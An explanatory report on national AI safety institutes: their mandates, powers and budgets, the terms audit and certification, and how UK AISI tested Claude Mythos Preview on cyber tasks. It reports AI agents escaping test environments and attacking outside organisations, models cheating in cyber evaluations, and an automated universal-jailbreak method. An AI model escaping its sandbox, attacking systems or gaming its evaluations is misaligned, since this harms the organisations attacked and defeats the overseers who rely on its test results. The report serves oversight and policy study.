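# What national AI safety institutes can do in audit, certification and learning across sectors

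## What AI safety institutes are, and what audit and certification mean

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that evaluates advanced AI and advises its government on the risks. Its staff mostly study frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Ten such bodies now belong to an international network. Their official names vary and increasingly leave out the word "safety". Most can neither compel a company to hand over a model nor stop its release. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law.

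### Where the institutes came from

The idea of a national AI safety institute came from the UK. In April 2023 the UK government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November 2023, while hosting a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives two reasons for creating the institute. Most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that touch on national security also require very sensitive knowledge, which only governments can use.

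The United States announced an institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that these three were similar in design, with technical specialists working inside government, a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers.

Institutes spread more widely after a second summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), declaring their ambition to build a network of such institutes. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists the current members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but are not on that list. Germany formally decided to found an institute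 only on 8 June 2026, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and since October 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. As their names changed, both institutes shifted their priorities, mainly towards national security, but they still test models.

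### What they do

Araujo and colleagues identify three functions common to the first institutes: research, standards and international cooperation. Evaluation, which means testing what a model can do or tends to do, is part of all three. Researchers design tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping an attacker break into a computer network. A test that others can repeat may become a guideline or benchmark, and then a standard. Governments that run the same tests have a shared basis for comparing results and making agreements.

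"Standards" covers two jobs here. Developing a standard means working out good practice and writing it down. Setting one means making that text official and often enforceable, and Araujo and colleagues found that few institutes planned to do this. In Britain the job had fallen to a separate AI Standards Hub, so the British founding paper lists different core functions: evaluations, foundational research, and the exchange of information between companies, governments and the public. Any work on incident reports would grow out of that exchange of information.

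The UK government also set limits on its institute's role, writing that it was not a regulator, would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would not designate any system "safe". A year later, after evaluating 16 models, the AI Security Institute repeated the point, saying its tests were not "government safety certificates". It declined to certify models partly because an evaluation can miss abilities that a model has and cannot prove that safeguards will hold. Araujo and colleagues argue that the lack of hard powers also helped the first institutes by keeping them small, quick and out of political fights over regulation.

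The best-known institute has said from the start that it does not provide certification. Whether that was the right choice depends on what certification means, and people use the word loosely.

### The terms, in one hospital purchase

In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants to buy an AI assistant that summarises patients' notes and drafts discharge letters. The small software firm selling it pays a large AI company for access to a frontier model, then adds its own instructions and a link to the hospital's records. The AI company is the developer because it built the model, the hospital is the deployer because it uses the system, and the software firm is the supplier between them. Rules differ from country to country, but the roles might be divided this way.

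| Task | Who would do it | What they would issue |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the model | An AI safety institute, or the developer's own staff | A test report, often partly secret |
| Evaluation of the assistant | The supplier or the hospital | Error rates on a sample of patients' notes |
| Audit | An outside audit firm | An audit report that reaches a conclusion |
| Certification | A certification body | A certificate that names a published standard |
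| Accreditation | A national accreditation body | A formal finding that the certification body is fit for the work |
| Regulation | The medical regulator | A permission, a condition or an order, with the force of law |

**Evaluation.** The institute's evaluation tests whether the model would help someone mount a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon, while the hospital's measures how often the assistant leaves an allergy out of a letter. A model could do well on either and badly on the other. Some critics of the institutes have argued that testing a model by itself will never show how it behaves in all the places where people use it. An evaluation also need not include a verdict. If it finds two omissions in a thousand letters, someone still has to decide whether that is too many.

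How much an evaluator can find out depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, which is all the hospital will get, the evaluator can only put questions to the model and read its answers. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine the model's internals, including its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Gray-box access falls between the two and might include the model's written reasoning or samples of internal logs.

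**Audit.** In an audit, someone other than the developer checks claims, systems and practices against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion. In the hospital's case, the supplier could be audited too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies. The auditor would verify specific claims, such as that the developer tests every update before customers receive it, and evaluate the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. This takes documents, logs and staff interviews as well as tests of the model. The audit report should give the scope, the conclusion and the reasoning behind it, how much confidence the work supports, and the conditions under which the conclusion stays valid. The company's board might see the full report and the hospital a shortened version.

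Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the model on which that company builds. The hospital cannot ensure that this happens, however diligent it is. It can make demands of its supplier, but it has no contract with the developer and little chance of getting the developer to admit auditors.

The meaning of "audit" is not settled, either. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) counts exploratory evaluations and monitoring as forms of audit. The narrower meaning is more useful to a buyer, because a hospital manager who hears that a system has passed an audit will assume that somebody checked it against a standard and reached a conclusion.

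A **certificate** is a formal statement by a third party that a product, organisation or person meets a published standard. It matters which of these was certified. The standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers the management system through which an organisation runs its AI work. If the supplier shows the hospital a certificate against it, the hospital learns that the supplier has orderly procedures, but nothing about how the assistant handles allergies. A certificate for the assistant itself would be separate, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) left the certification of AI products outside its scope.

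The roadmap did consider certificates for people, such as individual auditors, and for processes, such as a method of testing for bias. It warned that certifying processes too early would suggest a consensus that experts had not reached. The same concern applies to most certification in a young field, because certification requires an agreed standard.

**Accreditation** is a formal finding that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial enough to do its work. It is needed because anyone can issue a certificate. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, grants it. The UK government reported in September 2025 that certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but that none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. UKAS was then still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

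Even specialists blur certification and accreditation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest that UKAS could "certify" firms that evaluate AI. In the roadmap's terms, UKAS would be accrediting them. The slip is harmless in an opinion piece, but in a law or contract it could leave a hospital relying on an evaluator whose competence nobody had assessed.

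**Regulation.** The tasks described so far produce information or a formal opinion. A sector regulator, which has legal power over one industry such as medicines, aviation or finance, can also forbid the sale of a product. If the medical regulator decided that the assistant counted as a medical device, it might demand proof of safety before any hospital could use it, and order hospitals to stop using it if something went wrong. It could also make certification by an accredited body, which is otherwise voluntary, a condition of doing business. The other tasks usually become binding through regulation.

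Assurance covers the testing, audit and certification that give others grounds to trust a system. Conformity assessment, an older and narrower term used by standards bodies, means checking things against requirements, and ISO (2020) maintains an international vocabulary for it. According to BSI, the British standards body, a first, second or third party may do the checking. The supplier that tests its own assistant is a first party, the hospital that tests what it is about to buy is a second party, and an outsider with no stake in the sale is a third party. An AI safety institute is an unusual third party because taxpayers fund it and it has nothing to sell.

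Suppose the hospital buys the assistant. Six months later, the assistant leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary, and a nurse notices in time. This is an incident, which means an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The nurse files a report, which raises the question of who else should read it.

### Two kinds of learning across sectors

People use "cross-sector learning" for two activities that have little in common.

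One kind of learning across sectors is borrowing oversight methods from older industries. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, including the certification of civil aircraft, the audit of company accounts and the approval of medical software. They looked at how much of the work public bodies did themselves and how much they left to private auditors, and drew conclusions for AI. Such comparisons need care. Stein and colleagues did not measure which regimes work best, and Brundage and colleagues, who draw on finance and food safety among other fields, say these are not gold standards in every respect. They add that in many industries independent scrutiny began only after a major disaster, which is a poor precedent.

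The other activity is passing findings about AI between the sectors that use it. Cars and aircraft each entered a fairly well-defined domain with its own regulator, but frontier AI, as Brundage and colleagues observe, is entering many critical sectors at once. The model behind the hospital's assistant may also be drafting a bank's replies to complaints. If the nurse finds that it tends to miss details in long records, the bank should know too, but her report will probably go only to the medical regulator.

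The companies are not well placed to fill the gap, because competition law and concern for intellectual property limit what rival firms tell one another. For that reason, the UK government suggested in 2023 that its institute could act as a "trusted intermediary". The government also proposed helping to set up a clear process for academics and the public to report harms from AI. The Seoul signatories likewise listed monitoring AI harms and safety incidents among their possible joint activities.

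A university can borrow methods from another sector, because this takes historical study and good judgement about analogies. Passing findings between sectors requires a permanent channel, a promise of confidentiality, and someone who can work out whether a fault lies in the shared model or only in one supplier's product. The medical regulator may well lack the skill to trace faults in this way, while an institute that already tests frontier models has at least some of it.

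### Which tasks fit

Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Someone will have to decide what those auditors check and whether they are competent to do it.

Experts at a workshop summarised in *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) saw possible roles for the institutes in evaluating models, developing standards and coordinating third parties. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to help build a domestic market in AI assurance. They concede that this would require a political decision to widen its mandate, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff, who are its main asset. The institute currently concentrates on security risks from advanced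 AI, so the hospital's purchase is largely outside its remit.

Araujo and colleagues credit the first institutes' narrow remit with much of their early success, but they also acknowledge that combining technical expertise and regulatory power in one agency could produce better rules. The best arrangement may differ by task, because judging an audit firm's independence requires different skills and legal powers from testing a model for knowledge of nerve agents. The question is therefore which of these tasks suit an institute founded mainly for research and testing.

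## Mandates, powers and budgets of the existing institutes

An institute needs authority, money and people to take on a new task. The table compares nine of the ten members of the international network, leaving out Kenya, which has announced no details of its institute. It also includes India, which has an institute but is not a member of the network.

| Institute | Legal basis and parent body | Staff and budget | Power to demand access | Power to act on findings | Role in standards, audit or certification |
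|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No statute; Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, since July 2026 | Over 100 technical staff; £66m a year (2026) | None | None | Develops test methods and tools; does not certify |
| US | No statute of its own; NIST, in the Commerce Department | Up to $10m (fiscal year 2026) | None | None | Writes guidelines; helps industry write voluntary standards |
| EU AI Office | AI Act; European Commission's technology department | Within the Commission's budget | Yes, for general-purpose models | Yes, including fines | Enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models |
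| Japan | No statute of its own; Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 23 staff (2024) | None | None | Publishes voluntary guides |
| Singapore | Government designation (May 2024); Nanyang Technological University | S$10m a year (2024) | None | None | Research, with the Infocomm Media Development Authority |
| South Korea | AI framework law, in force since January 2026; a state electronics research institute | At least 30 staff, 10–20bn won a year (plan of 2024) | None | None | Research and evaluation |
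| Canada | No statute; federal innovation ministry | C$50m over five years (2024) | None | None | Research, partly through the research institute CIFAR |
| Australia | No statute; Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9m over four years (November 2025) | None | None | Testing and advice to government |
| France | Government decision (January 2025); national security secretariat and economy ministry | Draws on existing public bodies (2025) | None | None | Coordinates research on evaluation |
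| India | No statute; IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Up to 200m rupees to start (2024) | None | None | Works on standards through partner institutions |

Several of these figures are plans that governments announced when they founded their institutes, so actual spending may differ. Canada's funding works out to C$10 million a year and Australia's to about A$7.5 million. The British institute's budget is several times larger than any other in the table, but the institute has no power over companies.

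### The UK's AI Security Institute

Ministers founded, renamed and moved the UK institute by announcement, and Parliament never passed a law to create it. In July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute under a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, oversees the institute.

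The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation designed "like a startup in the government". It has £66 million a year, a further £15 million or more for grants, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. These resources allow it to run its own experiments, whereas a poorer institute might have to rely on what developers report.

The UK institute has no right to see a model. In April 2024 many companies had still not given the British and American institutes their newest models before release. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said many were waiting for the two institutes to agree on common testing rules. By February 2026 the UK institute had access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

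Such agreements can give the institute real influence. In one reported case, its testers found several serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launching the model. If the developer had refused, the institute could have done little more than warn ministers.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech fell outside that focus.

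The change gave more prominence to security, which the institute already covered, and dropped bias. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, instead describes a broader mandate that added AI-enabled cyberattacks and hostile uses of AI. That is hard to accept, because the institute was already testing models for cyber abilities before it changed its name.

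The loss matters most to ordinary buyers. If the hospital's assistant summarised notes less accurately for patients who speak little English, the medical regulator could act, but it would probably get little help from the government's main AI testing team.

Besides weapons and hacking, the institute studies how AI systems could influence people's views and how society can cope as AI spreads through critical sectors. In December 2025 it reported that nearly 10 per cent of UK citizens used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week. No statute defines "security", so ministers and staff have a good deal of freedom to decide what it covers. A later government could therefore drop any of this work as easily as an earlier one dropped its work on bias.

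### The US centre

Like the rest of NIST, the American centre does not regulate companies. NIST describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing commercial systems. Its staff sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They also assess foreign systems for security flaws and hidden behaviour.

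The centre can evaluate open-weight models without the developer's permission, because anyone can download their weights. NIST lists among its recent projects an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and the centre later assessed GLM-5.2, another open-weight model from China. It can therefore study leading Chinese models in depth whenever it likes, but it needs American companies' consent to access their closed models.

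The centre's most obvious weakness is its small budget. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is about one-eighth of what the British institute receives, by the estimate in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The centre's leadership has also been unstable. A new director took over in April 2026, but the government fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director as well.

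In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise spending of $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill, called that sum "insufficient". Roll Call reported that he proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. How much it needs depends on what it has to do. Ten million dollars a year can pay for some testing and guidance, but it would cover little of the cost of regularly auditing several very large companies.

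The centre's purpose changed when it was first renamed, in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, and said the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation. The centre also took on the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

In March, NIST (2026) listed the centre's new priorities as supporting the adoption of AI across the US economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

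The second change, in October 2026, was mostly to vocabulary. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the State Department ordered its staff to use it in official communications (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). Purdue University's web page *National Institute of Standards and Technology* still has the 2025 wording of the centre's mission sentence. The current version differs only in using "SI" instead of "AI".

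The White House has meanwhile asked more of companies but given the centre no power over them. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Officials gained no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by the time of CBS News' September report, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

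Critics object to how much of this rests on trust. ABC News compared the centre with the federal agency for car safety, which crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national standards. The AI centre cannot set binding standards and has stopped publishing its model assessments. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and two months later his administration had not said how it would monitor them. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues more generally that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs purely out of faith in institutions, without verifiable evidence.

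The centre's work on guidance has held up better. In October 2026 it joined the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, in publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) take significant actions that nobody told them to take. A month later, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, or how much more a person can do with AI than without it. Both texts suit NIST, a standards agency that has always written down good practice.

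### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is the only body in the table that can make a company cooperate. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI law, it can demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose models on the European market, and it can evaluate their models itself. If a company breaks the rules, or its model poses a serious systemic risk, the office can request changes. The Commission can also restrict the model's access to the market and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

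These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. A developer does not need the office's approval before releasing a model, so the powers do not amount to a licensing system. Unlike in Britain or the United States, however, a company cannot simply decline to answer the office.

The office's first big test concerns two American companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in mid-October that the EU was investigating both.

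The Commission was "investigating" only in the loose sense that it had sent the companies requests for information, asking for details of the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December 2026 it had announced no formal investigation.

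The law may not cover these incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disputed whether it does as soon as the inquiry became public. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. However, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

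Whether the AI Act covers an agent that escapes from a laboratory depends on when a company's duty to assess risk begins. If the duty begins only when a model goes on the market, the escape falls outside the Act, however much damage the agent does, and other laws would have to deal with it. If the duty also covers the development of a model that the company intends to sell, an escape during testing suggests that the company assessed the risk badly. Timing also raises a question, because OpenAI's breach happened after the duties took effect but before the enforcement powers did.

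The answer will affect other developers too. Developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else can, and an enforcement body that must wait for a release cannot act during that period.

The EU's approach also puts it at odds with the US, a fellow member of the international network. The AI Office may soon enforce European law against American developers, while the US centre's mandate includes resisting foreign regulation of American technology that it considers excessive. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK institute as coordinator. All its members can still do this work together. In July 2025, for example, they ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

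### Coordinating institutes in Japan and India

Other governments have built institutes that mostly coordinate the work of other bodies. Japan's institute had only about 23 staff in 2024. It belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already dealt with computer security. A council brings together the ministries and agencies concerned with AI, a steering committee directs the work, and a secretariat of six teams carries it out. Each ministry keeps its powers over its own industries.

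An institute of this kind has influence mainly through what it writes. For example, Japan AISI's incident response guide, AI-IRS, starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable". Japan AISI argues that the usual procedures for computer failures do not deal with systems that make decisions for reasons nobody can observe, or that behave abnormally in ways nobody can control. An organisation that cannot tell how far a fault has spread may shut down far more than it needs to. The guide therefore includes in an evaluation whether staff can see what the system is doing and whether they can contain it.

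A Japanese hospital could apply this advice to its own systems without a contract with the developer of the underlying model. The guide has no legal force, so the hospital could also ignore it.

India gave its institute a coordinating role after considering a stronger one. In October 2024 its electronics and IT ministry consulted companies including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as universities and civil society groups. It then shifted the planned institute's focus from regulation to setting standards, identifying risks and detecting harm. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute on 30 January 2025.

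The Indian government calls its institute's design "hub and spoke". A small hub inside the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, works through partners such as the Indian Institutes of Technology, technology firms and UNESCO. The institute could initially draw on 200 million rupees, or roughly $2.4 million. That is too little to build a testing team like Britain's, but it can pay for research that Britain is unlikely to do. The institute's stated purpose is to work with Indian data and to reflect the country's many languages and cultures. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might well comply in another language, and evaluators in London or San Francisco could easily miss this.

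The drawback of coordinating institutes is that their expertise and access are scattered. A developer may agree to show an unreleased model to one government team in a secure setting but will hesitate to show it to a dozen universities. Coordinating institutes are therefore better placed to write guidance and hear from many sectors than to test frontier models before release.

### What the institutes can already do, and what needs a law

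All ten bodies can test models that developers hand over or that anyone can download, and they can publish methods and advice. The UK institute and the US centre could also audit companies that consent, probably without a new law in either country. Both bodies, especially the US centre, would need more staff, including people experienced in examining company records.

Whether the institutes can offer voluntary certification depends mainly on policy. British ministers would have to let their institute call systems "safe", which they currently refuse to do. The US centre's mandate covers guidelines, evaluations and help with voluntary standards, and issuing certificates would stretch that mandate considerably. The AI Office has powers to enforce the AI Act, so it would probably need an amendment to the Act to issue its own certificate for frontier models.

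UKAS already handles accreditation in Britain, and in the United States NIST runs a voluntary programme that accredits testing laboratories. An institute's existing mandate would allow it to supply the technical criteria for judging AI auditors. Replacing the accreditor, or making accreditation compulsory for anyone who audits AI, would require legislation.

Similarly, any institute can invite incident reports, but a legal duty to report would need an Act of Congress or, in Britain, of Parliament. The ninth of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA is to notify the government, but a company breaks no rule by ignoring it. Governments have more freedom with their own departments. Japan's council, for instance, could ask ministries to pass on what they learn about AI failures in their industries, subject to existing confidentiality laws.

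An institute needs legislation to overrule a company, whether by examining a model that the developer wants to keep private, delaying a release, or punishing a false statement. The AI Office already has many of these powers over general-purpose models, but it cannot require approval in advance. The American bill to put the centre into law would make the centre harder to abolish or reorganise, but a legal footing and an authorised budget do not in themselves oblige a developer to do anything.

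Government purchasing can partly make up for an institute's limited power over developers. The US centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI systems during procurement. An agency can refuse to buy a system that tests badly without any new power over the developer, so the centre's findings carry some weight with companies that want federal customers. This influence does not extend to models that a company sells only to private buyers or has not yet offered for sale.

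## How an institute tests a model before release

In a typical pre-release test, the developer agrees to share the model, and the institute chooses which risks to look for. Its staff build or select tasks, run the model on them and score the results. They then tell the developer and the government what they found. The developer may fix some of the problems, and some of the results become public.

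The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview shows most of these steps. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and the institute published its findings on the model's hacking abilities the same month. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Anthropic considered the model too powerful for general release.

### Access and the choice of risks

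The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needs the developer's agreement to test a model before release. It has arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. The US centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that same month, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

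An agreement must specify which version of the model the testers get, how long they can use it and whether they can read its written reasoning. AISI's account of the Mythos Preview test does not give these terms. METR, a private American research group, disclosed more when it assessed a later model, Mythos 5.1. It had access for ten business days and could read the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). Anthropic did not pay METR, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

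The institute then decides what to test for. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the international network's first guide for evaluators, advises them to write down why they are testing and exactly what they are measuring before running any tests. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the French institute suggests starting from the decision the test will inform and asking which results would change it. AISI's published report on Mythos Preview covers only cyberattacks, though the institute also tests models for knowledge of chemistry and biology, the strength of their safeguards and willingness to sabotage safety research.

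### The tasks, and the tool that runs them

AISI used two kinds of cyber task. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Scoring is simple, because the model either produces the flag or does not. The tasks come in four levels of difficulty, from "technical non-expert" to "expert".

Each capture-the-flag task tests a narrow skill, whereas a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. A second range, Cooling Tower, involves operational technology, the computer systems that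 control physical equipment.

Writing new tasks is slow, but a model that has seen a public test's questions in training may score higher on them than it would on unfamiliar ones. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk.

AISI runs its tests with Inspect, a software framework it wrote and released as open source in April 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a procedure by which the model attempts them, and a scorer. For hacking tasks, the model works inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from everything else.

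In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used Inspect to test six models on programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. On the programming and mathematics tasks, a model could run commands and Python code, read the output and decide what to do next. When the record of its work grew too long, Inspect replaced the earlier parts with a summary so the attempt could continue. The model could keep submitting answers until it solved the task or reached a limit.

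One such limit is the token budget. Tokens are the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and evaluators count them to measure how much computing an attempt uses.

Because Inspect is open source, anyone can examine the software that runs a test, even if the tasks are secret. AISI has added a collection of ready-made evaluations, a kit for building sandboxes, and Inspect Scout, which helps evaluators search transcripts of a model's work. Other institutes can use these tools without paying to develop their own.

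### What Mythos Preview could do

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. AISI averaged five runs, each with up to 50 million tokens.

AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, each of up to 100 million tokens. It took over the whole network in three of them, which no earlier model had done, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure reveals little about its skill with industrial equipment.

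A month later AISI tested a newer version, or checkpoint, of the same model, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, according to the AISI post that Shah quotes. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10 to 60 per cent, so the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is more informative, since one genuine success is enough to prove that a model can do a task.

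Both versions were called Mythos Preview. Anyone using the April report in June would have been relying on a test of an older version.

AISI's ranges had no human defenders and few of the security tools found in a real company, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended business networks once it had a way in, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

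### From scores to fixes

A score needs checking before anyone acts on it. If a model refuses a task or a tool breaks, the attempt counts as a failure even though the model may be able to do the task. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that looked for such problems. A model can also score well by cheating, without having the skill the task was meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

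How a developer can respond to a finding depends on its type, and weak safeguards are the easier type to address. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals on many subjects. The method worked against the best-defended systems. A developer can block such an attack and ask the testers to try again. One developer similarly fixed weaknesses related to biological weapons that the institute had found before a launch.

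A hacking ability is harder to remove, because defenders need the same skill to find flaws in their own software. The developer can instead restrict who gets the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The government can also warn potential victims. In its report, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep thorough logs, and referred them to a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre.

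The report gives the tasks, budgets, scores and weaknesses of the ranges. It does not give the dates of the tests or what AISI told Anthropic, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic changed anything as a result. The Canadian institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about purpose and method but hold back dangerous data and details of jailbreaks. This sensible rule would allow an institute to publish how many days its testers had.

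### When several institutes test the same model

Two competent teams might get different results when testing the same model. The international network has examined this problem in three joint exercises. It mainly studied testing methods and did not set out to judge whether any model was safe.

In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used public tests that included school mathematics problems and a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores, in per cent:

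| Institute | Mathematics | Reading | Approach to the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The teams' mathematics results differed because their software set different limits on the length of the model's answers and extracted the final answer in different ways. The teams found this by sharing their code and logs, and once they fixed it, the results nearly matched.

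The American team scored almost ten points higher in reading than the British team with the same model because it chose to spend extra time improving its instructions. Both scores are valid. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get, but an institute worried about attackers needs a score like the American one, which is closer to what a determined user could get.

In the second exercise, published in February 2025, institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages and used another model to grade the answers. The automated grades looked fairly similar across languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that human reviewers then found errors in several of these grades, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Because the teams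 had agreed on prompts for the cyber tests in advance this time, they had much less work reconciling results afterwards.

The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. The agents behaved safely in about 40 per cent of the English tasks. The highest pass rates in an earlier exercise on conversation were about 99 per cent, but the tasks and models differed, so the comparison is rough. The two models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and were too lenient in most languages.

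In the cyber part of that exercise, two open models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. A better model might have worked around them, but the teams may still have underestimated what these two models could do.

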